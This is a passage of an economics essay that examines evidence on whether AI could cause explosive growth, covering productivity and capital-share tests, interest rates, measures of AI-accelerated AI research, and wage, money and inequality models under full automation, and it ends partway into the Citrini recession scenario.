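If the present economy were moving towards full automation, several things should change before growth became explosive. Productivity growth would rise as machines took over more tasks. A larger share of income would go to the owners of capital, who would buy more machines, especially computers. Lenders who expected to be much richer would demand higher interest. AI research might speed up before any of this, because software can improve without new factories. Some of these signs had appeared by October 2026, but most of those had ordinary explanations.

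### Nordhaus's six tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), William Nordhaus, a Yale economist best known for his work on climate change, turned such expectations into six tests and applied them to the United States. He defines a singularity as growth above 20 per cent a year, and argues that faster computers can produce one only if they easily replace labour, energy and materials, meaning that the elasticity of substitution (σ) is above 1.

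In his simulation, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year and σ is 1.25. Growth passes 20 per cent a year when the owners of capital receive about 80 per cent of income, and exceeds the chart's range after about 70 years. This is a Type I explosion, since the rate of innovation never changes, as Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out. By year 80, wages are also growing by 200 per cent a year, although workers receive only a tiny share of total income.

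Nordhaus first tested whether σ is above 1, but found that estimates for the whole economy are too close to 1 to tell. He then tested whether growth in total factor productivity is rising. This is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital don't explain. It was fastest in the 1950s, and was only 1 per cent a year from 2000 to 2014.

The share of income going to capital rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000. At that pace it would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years. But some economists think much of the rise comes from housing or from errors in the figures. Information capital, which means computers, software and similar assets, also became a larger part of the capital stock, but would take more than a century to dominate it. Total capital per unit of output fell slowly from 1960, whereas Nordhaus expected it to rise at an accelerating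 rate.

In his last test, Nordhaus checked whether productivity could be soaring unnoticed because statisticians can't value apps and better phones. If they were missing improvements in the technology that firms buy, firms in other industries would appear to produce more and more from the same inputs. He found no broad rise of this kind.

Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was at least a century away. This estimate is less reliable than his test results because it extends past trends at a steady pace, and those trends would speed up if the economy were on the path in his simulation. His data also end around 2014, before modern AI systems existed, and he published the final version of the paper in 2021, before most firms had used one.

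### The tests rerun in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators of explosive growth, including three of Nordhaus's. Its 1 July 2026 update rates two of the 12 as strong evidence, four as mild and six as neutral, and finds "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

| Nordhaus's test | His result | Stanford's rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
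| σ above 1 | Ambiguous | Left out |
| Rising productivity growth | Negative | Neutral |
| Rising capital share | Positive | Strong |
| Accelerating rise in capital per unit of output | Negative | Left out |
| Rising share of information capital | Positive | Mild for equipment, strong for software and research |
| Productivity growth that statistics miss | Negative | Left out |

The lab left out capital per unit of output because nobody can be sure which way it should move. The ratio might rise at first, if firms build many data centres before getting much output from them. But it falls once machines can do all the work, because each unit of capital then produces more and more, as in the earlier equations for machine labour. So Nordhaus's negative result on this test should count as only weak evidence against an approaching break.

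An indicator can earn a strong rating just by climbing at its old pace, because the lab compares it with a flat trend. For each indicator, the lab simulates where it might have gone after 2019 if its trend had gone flat in 2010. A value above 80 per cent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95 per cent as strong. The lab describes both of the indicators rated strong, the capital share and the share of software and research in business assets, as continuing their historical trends. By chance alone, two or three of the 12 indicators should land in the mild or strong range. Six did, but several of them measure nearly the same thing.

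Two indicators bear directly on whether machines could produce more machines without paid labour. The first is the share of spending on electronics that ultimately goes to owners of capital rather than to workers, counting payments throughout the supply chain. If that share reached 100 percent, no paid labour would remain anywhere in the chain, and the industry could in principle reproduce itself. The share is flat or falling slightly. The second indicator is the highest such share in any industry, which is also flat and is lower than it was earlier this century.

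### The interest-rate test

Output statistics describe the past, whereas bond prices depend on what investors expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using bond prices to forecast advanced AI. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save. Either belief, if enough investors held it, should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

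The simplest version, the Ramsey rule, is Binder's saving formula rearranged:

real interest rate = ρ + g/s

where ρ now includes any risk of death, g is the growth rate of consumption, and s, the inverse of Binder's η, measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years. With ρ at 1 per cent and s at 1, growth of 1 per cent gives a real rate of 2 per cent, which is near recent experience. Growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. Estimates of s run from 0.2 to 2, and even at 2 the rate would be 16 per cent.

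Chow and his colleagues tested the link between expected growth and real interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, and growth forecasts from 89 countries. They found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates. But inflation-linked bonds have existed for only a few decades, so there are few separate ten-year periods to compare, and no country's growth forecast in that time has come close to 30 per cent.

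In an earlier version of their paper, Chow and colleagues noted that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. A third possibility is that investors thought a break was quite possible but not likely. If an extra dollar would be worth nothing to its owner after a break, because everyone would be either very rich or dead, then a bond that matures after the possible break loses at most a fraction of its value equal to the probability of the break. Spread over the life of the bond, that loss limits how much its yield can rise.

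| Probability of a break before the bond matures | Largest rise in yield, 10-year bond | Largest rise in yield, 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.35 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 90% | 23 points | 7.7 points |

If investors saw an even chance of a break within ten years, American real interest rates would rise far above anything seen since the Treasury first sold inflation-linked bonds in 1997. No such rise has happened. The effect of a one-in-ten chance within 30 years would be too small to distinguish from other movements in yields. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes the ten-year rate as elevated but "not decisively outside of the historical distribution". Its tracker rated this indicator neutral in an earlier edition and mild in the July 2026 edition. Heavy borrowing by governments, or by companies building data centres, could also raise rates.

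Low interest rates are weaker evidence against a coming boom if growth brings new things to buy. A person who expects a cure for ageing in 2040 has a good reason to save for it, even if everyone will be much richer by then. Chow and his colleagues accept that new goods could keep money valuable, so that expected growth need not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to the test, arguing that economic growth "is not really one thing". The same is true if people care only about keeping up with others, since a boom that lifts everyone equally leaves them no better off. And if investors fear that AI might make some of them poorer, they may save more as a precaution, which would hold rates down. None of these exceptions weakens the effect of expected extinction on interest rates.

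Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, argues that competition for wealth before advanced AI arrives would push interest rates up. If people who are already wealthy when it arrives get control of more AI workers, everyone has a reason to hold on to wealth beforehand. In his model, one-year rates rise to between 10 and 16 per cent, against about 3 per cent without the competition. On that view, today's rates are even stronger evidence that few investors expect a break soon.

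Share prices are a worse guide to an approaching break. Faster growth raises future profits, but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today, and a risk of extinction also lowers share prices. A stock-market boom is therefore consistent with several different beliefs about the future.

### Measurements of AI research

Economic data would lag behind a loop in which AI speeds up AI research, so the first signs of one should come from the AI companies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without any growth in human labour or computing power. The speed of AI progress so far isn't enough to meet this definition, because companies have kept adding computing power.

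They measure the strength of the loop with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems into one score. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Judging by reports of how much faster engineers work with AI, the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though the gain per point has been rising.

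Both numbers are rough. The paper lacks figures for how fast the companies' software is improving, how much each company spends on people and computers, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Two of its authors work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the estimate very loose and a first draft. The most uncertain part is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms, which is what the 9 per cent is supposed to measure. METR also lists several possible bottlenecks, such as data and computing power for experiments, but does not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and it does not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

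Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its own index in September 2026. By its count, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This is compatible with Claude's larger share of the work, because even if Claude finished its 26 per cent instantly, research that had to wait for the other 74 per cent would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

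The waiting is already visible in programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people checking the code have become the constraint at Anthropic. According to The Decoder, the company described three possible futures in June 2026: progress could stall, people could keep control of a far more productive research effort, or AI could take over its own development completely. Anthropic placed itself on the second path and thought a stall unlikely because it saw no flattening in progress yet. This is weak evidence against a stall, because logistic growth also shows no flattening until late.

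### Capability trends

The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace, and has not clearly sped up again. Kendiukhov's sign of an approaching singularity is an upward bend from a straight line on a logarithmic scale. In his basic model the bend comes only when machines match people, though he allows that it could begin earlier. The sign is hard to apply to Epoch's index because its points have no natural unit, so a straight line could represent either constant or increasing gains in usefulness.

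A straight line also wouldn't prove the loop is weak. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. This number compares how strongly each improvement helps produce the next with how quickly further improvements get harder. The loop can become self-amplifying while progress still looks ordinary, just as an epidemic can spread for weeks before hospitals notice. Progress can also be very fast without self-amplification if the researchers are productive.

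Ord showed that a singular date requires ever shorter rounds of improvement, so the time between one model and the better model it helps to build is also worth tracking. A company that trains its next model in six months instead of twelve has made an impressive gain, but it would have to keep shortening the cycle to reach a singular date, and training runs and experiments take time however clever the researcher is.

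Stanford HAI (2026), which compiles the annual AI Index, finds that AI systems now master in months tests that were meant to stay hard for years. Once most scores are near the maximum, a test can't show whether progress is accelerating.

### From capability to output

The gap between what AI can do and what the economy gets from it is clearest in software, where AI is unusually strong. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent, but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) adds that downloads didn't rise to match. Making coding 2.8 times as fast, with nothing else changed, would raise releases by 30 per cent if coding had been a little over a third of the work. The rest might be deciding what to build,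 testing it and getting it approved, and those steps would then be the weak links that limit output.

Many people use AI at work, but for only a small part of their working time. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that only about 13 per cent of working-age adults use generative AI every day. The share of all working hours that involve it rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent in mid-2025.

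Surveys differ on whether AI use is still growing. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that one recent survey found a fall in the share of workers using AI, while two others found that it was still rising towards half. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that 22 per cent of American firms use AI, up from 18 per cent eight months earlier. American firms expect to use it only slightly more than they do now, but firms in Britain, Germany and Australia expect a larger increase.

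Productivity statistics give optimists some support. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 per cent in 2025, against an average of 1.4 per cent over the previous decade. Fortune (2026) explains his reasoning. The government cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output grew at an estimated annual rate of 3.7 per cent in the last quarter. More output from fewer workers than expected means higher productivity. Brynjolfsson reads this as the start of a "harvest phase", after years in which firms spent money learning to use AI and saw little return. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that he also co-founded an AI consulting firm.

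The revision to jobs explains little of the jump by itself, because about 400,000 jobs out of some 160 million is a quarter of one per cent. AI could account for a good part of the rest. If AI made the hours in which people use it 25 per cent more productive, the rise in those hours from 4.1 to 5.7 per cent of the total would have added about 0.4 per cent to output per hour. But the 25 per cent is an assumption, and the record covers only one good year. American productivity grew at a similar pace for about a decade from the mid-1990s, as firms adopted computers and the internet, and then slowed. The lab's tracker, updated five months after Brynjolfsson's claim, showed no break in productivity growth.

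Investment has changed far more than output. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, up from $155 billion in 2022, and that forecasters expected roughly double the 2025 figure for 2026. They argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, and they infer from the spending how large a boom the companies must expect.

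That boom need not be explosive growth. If equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10 per cent return, $760 billion of spending has to bring in about $200 billion a year. Five years of spending at that level would have to bring in about $1 trillion a year, or roughly 3 per cent of American output. Customers around the world could pay that much without a change in the growth regime. Companies may also invest because they fear losing to a rival, in which case some will be wrong about the profits.

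### What forecasters expect

Forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades, partly because they describe different things. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Each date is a forecast of when a single system will pass a list of tests, some of them quite modest. A system could pass them all and still be too expensive or unreliable to replace many workers.

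*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which an AI system must be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree that such AI exists before 2100. If it arrives by then, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Both dates would be later if they included the possibility that it doesn't arrive this century.

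Economists have usually expected less. Chow and his colleagues cite a survey in which the median AI researcher expected human-level AI before 2050, and the median economist expected it after 2070. In a 2023 survey, 64 per cent of European economists thought AI would raise world growth to between 4 and 6 per cent over the next decade, although many added that they expected a smaller rise. The other 36 per cent expected no change. That survey is three years old, and AI has improved a great deal since. But even 6 per cent is a fifth of the threshold for explosive growth, so an economist could become much more optimistic about AI and still not expect a break.

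### A delayed break or none

Productivity growth of 1 or 2 per cent a year is consistent with either a late break or no break, and could remain so for decades. Some other observations would distinguish between the two possibilities.

The best test will come if the supply of computing power starts growing more slowly, which Cunningham and his colleagues think shortages of electricity or money could cause. If AI progress slows by the same proportion, most of it was coming from extra computers, and a break could not happen until more were added. If progress keeps its pace or speeds up, AI research has started to sustain itself. A company could run a smaller version of this test at any time by holding one team's computers and staff constant and measuring whether each new model shortens the work on the next.

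If AI learns to test and review software, the number of releases should catch up with coding activity, which would suggest that the bottlenecks are temporary. If coding keeps getting faster for several more years and the number of releases hardly rises, the remaining tasks are probably ones that AI doesn't do well. AI may also become very good at improving AI and at little else. Cunningham and his colleagues call these narrow capabilities, and an acceleration limited to them could leave the rest of the economy almost unchanged.

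Evidence of a break will take longer to appear in factories. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) finds that every wave of technology since the Second World War, including computers and the internet, made capital cheaper without making a dollar's worth of new capital more productive. If AI raised that productivity by even 1 per cent a year, growth would nearly double within about 13 years, the average life of equipment, and American government statistics would show it. For industry to become self-reproducing, the share of each dollar spent on electronics that goes to capital along the whole supply chain would have to climb towards 100 per cent, but so far it hasn't moved.

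The productivity gains of Brynjolfsson's harvest phase should also appear within a few years. If investment stays high into the 2030s and productivity growth falls back to 1.4 per cent, it will be hard to keep attributing the slow growth to the time firms need to learn. A crash in AI investment would be harder to interpret, because many railway and internet companies went bankrupt after their booms while people kept using the tracks and cables. A crash would be good evidence that no break is coming only if the models also stopped improving, or kept improving without speeding up research.

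## How work, money and markets could lose their function

Wages, jobs, money, prices and firms could lose their function for different reasons. Wages fall if machines that do the same work become cheap. Jobs disappear if employers offer less than people will accept or the law allows. Money and prices would become pointless only if nothing people wanted was scarce. Firms would lose their purpose if some other arrangement could own and run machines better.

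### How machines cap wages

Suppose a machine can cook 20 meals an hour and a person can cook two. If a restaurant can rent the machine for $200 an hour, it will pay a cook no more than $20 an hour, because ten cooks produce as much as one machine. If the rent falls to $20, the most a cook can earn is $2. Competition pushes the rent down, since investors keep building more machines as long as the rent more than covers the cost of building and running them.

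Cooks can escape this limit by moving to work that is more expensive to automate, but eventually there may be no such work. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) considers an economy where machines can do every task and the supply of computing power keeps growing. Each worker then earns at most the cost of the computing power that could replace them in the hardest task they can do.

Hanson (2001), in *Economic growth given machine intelligence*, modelled the path to that point. At first computers do only the few jobs where they have a strong advantage. This raises wages, because better work in one job makes all the others more valuable. Later computers take over most jobs. In the job on the border between human and computer work, a person's pay equals the cost of using a computer multiplied by the person's productivity advantage. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall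 nearly as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumed that these prices halve every two years, which would cut wages by about 97 per cent in ten years while output grew by about 45 per cent a year.

### Wages that rise before they fall

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by how much computing they take. In its model, machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises over time. They reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) when they can do every task people can. The table applies the paper's formula to an economy with ten units of capital per worker, in which tasks are poor substitutes for one another (σ = 0.2). Output and wages start at 1.

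| Tasks that machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63% |
| 88% | 10.7 | 3.4 | 32% |
| 91% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise through most of the process of automation because machines are plentiful and the tasks left to people limit output. But as more workers crowd into fewer tasks, their work stops being scarce. Pay then falls by about 85 per cent while automation advances by only nine percentage points. At 91 per cent automation, a worker earns the same as one unit of capital, and further automation changes nothing. Workers would have had little warning of the fall, because their pay had been rising until then.

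The table holds capital fixed. In reality, investors would build more machines, which makes the remaining human work more valuable, so wages depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions. If machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, output and wages both grow at roughly 2 per cent. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth version, a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks unautomated, and wages collapse but start to recover around year nine, once investment has caught up.

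That forecast of a recovery may be optimistic. *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?* (Berg, Buffie and Zanna, 2018) also found that wages fall and later rise, but in its model, where only capitalists and skilled workers save, the recovery can easily take generations.

Two further changes to Korinek and Suh's model have opposite effects. When they add a natural resource in fixed supply that earns 10 per cent of income, wages peak after about ten years even under slow automation. When they let machines do research, wages can rise without limit after the collapse, because better technology makes every worker more productive. They expect both effects but do not model them together, so they leave open whether wages would rise or fall in the long run.

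### A shrinking share of a steady wage

Labour's share of income can vanish without any fall in wages. In the simplest case, Restrepo's equation for output is

Y = A × (Q + cH)

where Q is the stock of computing power, H is the number of workers, c is the computing power that would replace one worker and A is the output from one unit of it. Take 100 workers, with A and c both equal to 1. If Q is 100, output is 200 and workers receive half of it. If Q grows to 9,900, output is 10,000 and workers receive 1 per cent, but each still earns 1. If machines also do research, A rises and wages rise with it, though more slowly than output.

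Machines can even raise wages. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* considers economies where capital could produce everything without people, but people still make it somewhat more productive. One example is Y = K + √(KL), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. If capital per worker rises from 100 to 10,000, the wage rises from 5 to 50, while labour's share of output falls from 4.5 to 0.5 per cent.

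Restrepo argues that total wages cannot end up below their level before AI, because a group of workers could otherwise set up a zone without AI and produce as much as they used to. This holds in Restrepo's model because workers originally produce everything unaided, so they lose nothing by leaving. In Korinek and Suh's model, workers start with machines, and their wage collapses from about 1.4 at the start to 0.5, which is exactly what they could produce without any machines. Workers today are in the same position as Korinek and Suh's, because a farmer who left the AI economy would still need a tractor, fuel and a field.

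Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if production relies on other scarce resources. He replies that AI would help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise, though people who own no land might not benefit.

### Comparative advantage

Many economists would object that people always have something to sell, even to machines that are better at everything. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin compare AI and people to people and ants. Advanced AI might still gain from trading with people, as people might from trading with ants, because it could use the time it saved for other things.

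Suppose that the cooking machine can also write reports.

| One hour of work | Meals | or reports | Reports given up per meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Person | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The machine is ten times as fast as people at cooking and a hundred times as fast at writing. If people cook for ten hours, they make 20 meals and free the machine for an hour, in which it can write 100 reports. They could have written only ten reports themselves in those ten hours. So it makes sense to leave cooking to people for as long as the machine can do more valuable work.

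This reasoning is correct, but it guarantees very little. An hour of human cooking saves six minutes of machine time, so nobody will pay more for that hour than the rent on six minutes of machine time. If the machine has to spend seven minutes instructing the cook and checking the food, nobody would hire the cook even for free.

If customers want a million meals and people can cook only 100,000, machines have to cook the rest, and the cost of machine cooking sets the price of every meal. Restrepo applies the same reasoning to economic growth in general. Machine output keeps expanding and the number of people does not, so any essential task that only people did would come to limit growth, and machines must eventually take it over. Only work that is not essential to growth, perhaps hospitality or crafts, might stay entirely human, and it would pay less than the cost of automating it.

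The larger problem is the cost of living. The theory of comparative advantage shows that people earn more by trading than by not trading, but they can still earn too little to eat. If growing one person's food takes a fifth of a hectare and farmland rents for $500 a hectare per year, the land costs $100 a year. If data-centre owners will pay $50,000 a hectare to put solar panels on the same land, the cost rises to $10,000 a year, while a cook on $2 an hour earns about $4,000. A machine that runs on one kilowatt needs only about a hundredth of a hectare of panels, which would cost $500 a year in rent. These figures are invented, but they show how land could become too expensive for growing people's food and still be worth renting to power machines. Hanson likewise warns that wages could fall below human subsistence if machines cost less to keep running.

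Such a squeeze may be a long way off. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) estimate that owners of natural resources receive about 5 per cent of world income, and they see few signs that this share is rising. They expect it to reach 100 per cent only when solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

### Jobs after wages fall

These wage models assume that anyone who wants to work can do so at the going rate, but actual labour markets have minimum wages, benefits and commuting costs. If the law requires $15 an hour and machines cap the value of a cook's work at $2 an hour, employers will stop hiring cooks. Some people would also choose to stop working. Hanson finds that people who live mainly on income from capital work fewer hours once their wages are negligible compared with that income.

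Jobs could also survive because customers want a person to do the work. If people spent 5 per cent of all income on services that only humans could provide, and output grew fiftyfold, those services would bring in 2.5 times today's total output, or about four times what all workers earn now. But customers might be unable to tell a robot from a person, and Korinek and Suh point out that people may find it hard to defend human judges if machines become much fairer. They also calculate that a government could keep wages growing by holding back automation, but that society would eventually give up almost all of the output that full automation would have produced.

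Restrepo's title refers to another kind of loss, that of workers' importance to the economy. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse. In the AI economy he describes, workers might still have jobs and reasonable pay, but living standards would hardly change if they stopped working.

### Whether money would stop mattering

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has repeatedly predicted the end of money since late 2025. Royle (2025) reports his view that salaries will disappear and money will then be irrelevant. In January 2026 he thought this would take ten to twenty years, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*. He also said that people would get by without savings, because everyone would have a universal "you can have whatever you want" income. Fortune reported that SpaceX's stock-market flotation in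 June made him the first trillionaire, and that he predicted AI and robots would run out of things to do for people. By July he had set a date, telling The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036," as quoted by Oluka (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Money Will Become Irrelevant Within a Decade*.

Musk reasons that people want money only to buy goods and services, so they will not need it if machines supply more of these than anyone can consume. This reasoning holds for any single good. Nobody pays for air, and food or medical advice could become nearly free. Binder's automated economy might give everyone a wealthy American's standard of living, but that may not end the need for money, since wealthy Americans still use it.

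People use money partly to buy things that factories cannot make more of. Only a few families can live on the most beautiful beach. Energy that runs one person's data centre is not available for another's, and in Restrepo's model the price of computing power settles above zero however much of it there is. Status depends on having what others lack. A singer can perform on only so many evenings, and a recording or a robot won't satisfy fans who want to see the singer in person. If other goods became free, people would have more to spend on these scarce ones, and their prices would probably rise. A society could allocate beach houses by lottery and concert tickets by queue, but that would require a political decision as well as abundance.

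Prices could be useful even without money or shops. Anyone who allocates computing power between medical research and film-making needs to know how much an extra hour of computing would add in each use. In Restrepo's model that amount is the market price, and a central planner who wanted to maximize output would have to calculate it too. Better planning software might replace markets, but it would still have to calculate the equivalent of prices.

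Automation would remove much of firms' role as employers but leave their role as owners. Trammell and Patel suggest that stock exchanges might become unnecessary. Companies bear the cost of a public listing to reach many savers, so few would list if a few people held nearly all wealth. In the United States, the share of corporate capital in private firms has already risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent. Trammell and Patel also suggest that, if private property no longer spread power widely, the state might as well own everything and benefit from the larger scale. In both cases, concentrated ownership would make the institution unnecessary even if goods were still scarce.

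### Why measured output becomes a poor guide

Statisticians measure growth by adding up different goods at a common set of prices. The choice of prices matters little when prices change slowly, but it could matter a great deal in an automated economy.

Imagine an economy that produces 100 machine-made goods and 100 hours of personal care, each priced at $1. Ten years later it produces 10,000 goods at one cent each and the same 100 hours of care at $1. Total spending is $200 in both years.

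| Prices used to compare the two years | Growth over ten years | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Old prices | 50 times | 48% |
| New prices | 2 times | 7% |
| Geometric mean of the two results | 10 times | 26% |

None of these answers is wrong. American statisticians use the third method, which puts this economy's growth just short of explosive. Measured at the old prices, growth would be well above the 30 per cent threshold. Measuring real wages raises the same problem. A carer who still earns $1 an hour can buy a hundred times as many goods as before, but only one hour of care. The models of Hanson, Restrepo, and Korinek and Suh avoid this problem because each has only one final product.

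Other changes would make the figures even less informative. Replacing a paid doctor with a free AI one reduces measured output, even if patients get better care. New products have no earlier price to compare with. Factories built by other factories count as investment, so output could soar while people consumed no more than before. Anyone who wanted to know how people were doing would have to look directly at what they could afford, including housing.

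### Losing a job, an income or a stake

A retired teacher with a pension fund no longer has a job but has an income and owns part of the economy. Someone who lives on a government payment also has an income, but owns no part of the economy and relies on the government to keep paying. Whether governments would do that after people lost their economic importance depends on political influence. Trammell and Patel concentrate on ownership, and their reasoning leads to the opposite of Musk's advice about savings. They argue that if machines earn all the income, only people who own capital will have an income without help from others.

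Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. They argue that once robots can use the hammers, accumulating capital will no longer have this effect.

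Present ownership is very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, the United States scores 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for share ownership. About a quarter of Americans have zero or negative net wealth, and as of 2022 some 42 per cent owned no shares. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually a home. Trammell and Patel consider a cheap house a particularly bad stake in an automated economy, because it contributes nothing to making robots, chips or energy. Most of its value is in an ageing building or in being close to other people, rather than in the amount of land. The price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

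The wealth gap could then widen through differences in saving alone. If two people with equal fortunes both earn 30 per cent a year, and one reinvests 90 per cent of the income while the other reinvests half, the first will be about seven times as rich after 20 years. At present, someone who starts with nothing can build wealth by saving from wages. If wages disappeared or became too low to save from, that person's wealth would depend almost entirely on inheritance, gifts or redistribution.

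Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) objects that a rising capital share need not approach 100 per cent. Capital can accumulate without limit only if its return always exceeds what savers demand plus depreciation, and fast progress raises depreciation by making machines obsolete sooner. If savers want 5 per cent and a $100,000 machine loses 10 per cent of its value each year, it has to earn $15,000 a year. If better models reduce its value by another 30 per cent, it has to earn $45,000. Accumulation might stop with capital receiving 70 per cent of income. Workers would then be much better off than in Trammell and Patel's case, since if output grew tenfold, their 30 per cent would be five times what they receive now.

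Binder's automated economy still grows very fast after replacing worn-out equipment, so obsolescence alone may not stop its growth. Scarce land is a more convincing limit, but it would shift income towards landowners rather than back to workers.

Trammell and Patel favour a steep, progressive tax on capital. Economic Forces replies that while labour still matters, such a tax discourages investment and so lowers wages. A government that imposed the tax too early could therefore hurt the people it meant to help, but if it waited, the capital might already have moved abroad. Trammell and Patel calculate that investors who put all their new money into a lower-tax country would have twice as much there as in the higher-tax country after about a decade if capital earns 5 per cent a year, and within a year if it earns 100 per cent.

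## Could rapid automation make the economy collapse?

The wage models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh assume that somebody buys whatever the machines produce. Several writers doubt this, because workers who lose their pay buy less. Firms that can't sell their goods then make fewer, so automation could reduce total output.

Economic collapse can mean that total output falls, as it did in the 1930s, or that output keeps rising while most households lose their income. Here the term means only a fall in output, though the loss of income could hurt people just as badly. Policy would need to increase spending if goods were going unsold, but divide income differently if a rich minority were buying everything.

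### The Citrini scenario

The idea reached Wall Street through Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), an essay dated 22 February and better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". According to Brady (2026), its authors are James Van Geelen, Citrini's founder, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. They wrote it as a memo from June 2028 looking back on a crash, and called it "a scenario, not a prediction".

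Shares fell the next day. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay Zeka'nın geleceği raporu, finans devlerinin hisselerini vurdu*, IBM lost 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000, and the delivery company DoorDash, one of the essay's examples, lost 6.6 per cent. The Turkish broadcaster also cites uncertainty over American trade policy. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests the essay may have partly caused the dip. FXStreet's *The Citrini report* attributes the fall to crowded positions, since investors who have all bet on the same theme will sell on any credible bad story. The fall is good evidence that investors were nervous, but not that the scenario is likely.

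In the scenario, the trouble starts because AI works well enough to replace office workers. Firms lay them off in 2026, profits rise, and the savings pay for more AI. A company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Official output grows quickly, but the people who lost their jobs spend less. Citrini calls the result "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate among households. Margins then shrink at the firms that sell to those households, so these firms buy more AI and lay off more people.

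By the second quarter of 2027 the country is in recession. Loans to software companies start to default in the third quarter, and markets crash in November. In June 2028 unemployment is 10.2 per cent, share prices are 38 per cent below their peak, and labour's share of output has dropped from 56 to 46 per cent in four years.

The scenario begins with rising output and ends with falling output, and Citrini is vague about how one turns into the other. Citrini writes that "the output is still there" in 2028, a year after the recession in its scenario began.

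One link in the chain doesn't reduce total spending. Citrini expects AI shopping assistants to wipe out middlemen's fees, with buyers' agents in big American cities earning less than 1 per cent on a house sale instead of 2.5 to 3 per cent. On a $500,000 house, the agent loses at least $7,500, but somebody else in the sale keeps that money and can spend it.

### Who would buy the output

Suppose a country has an income of 100. Workers receive 60 and spend 90 per cent of it, while owners of capital receive 40 and spend 40 per cent. Together they consume 70, and investment, exports and public spending make up the other 30. If automation then moves 30 from workers to owners, workers spend 27 less, owners spend 12 more, and consumption falls by 15.

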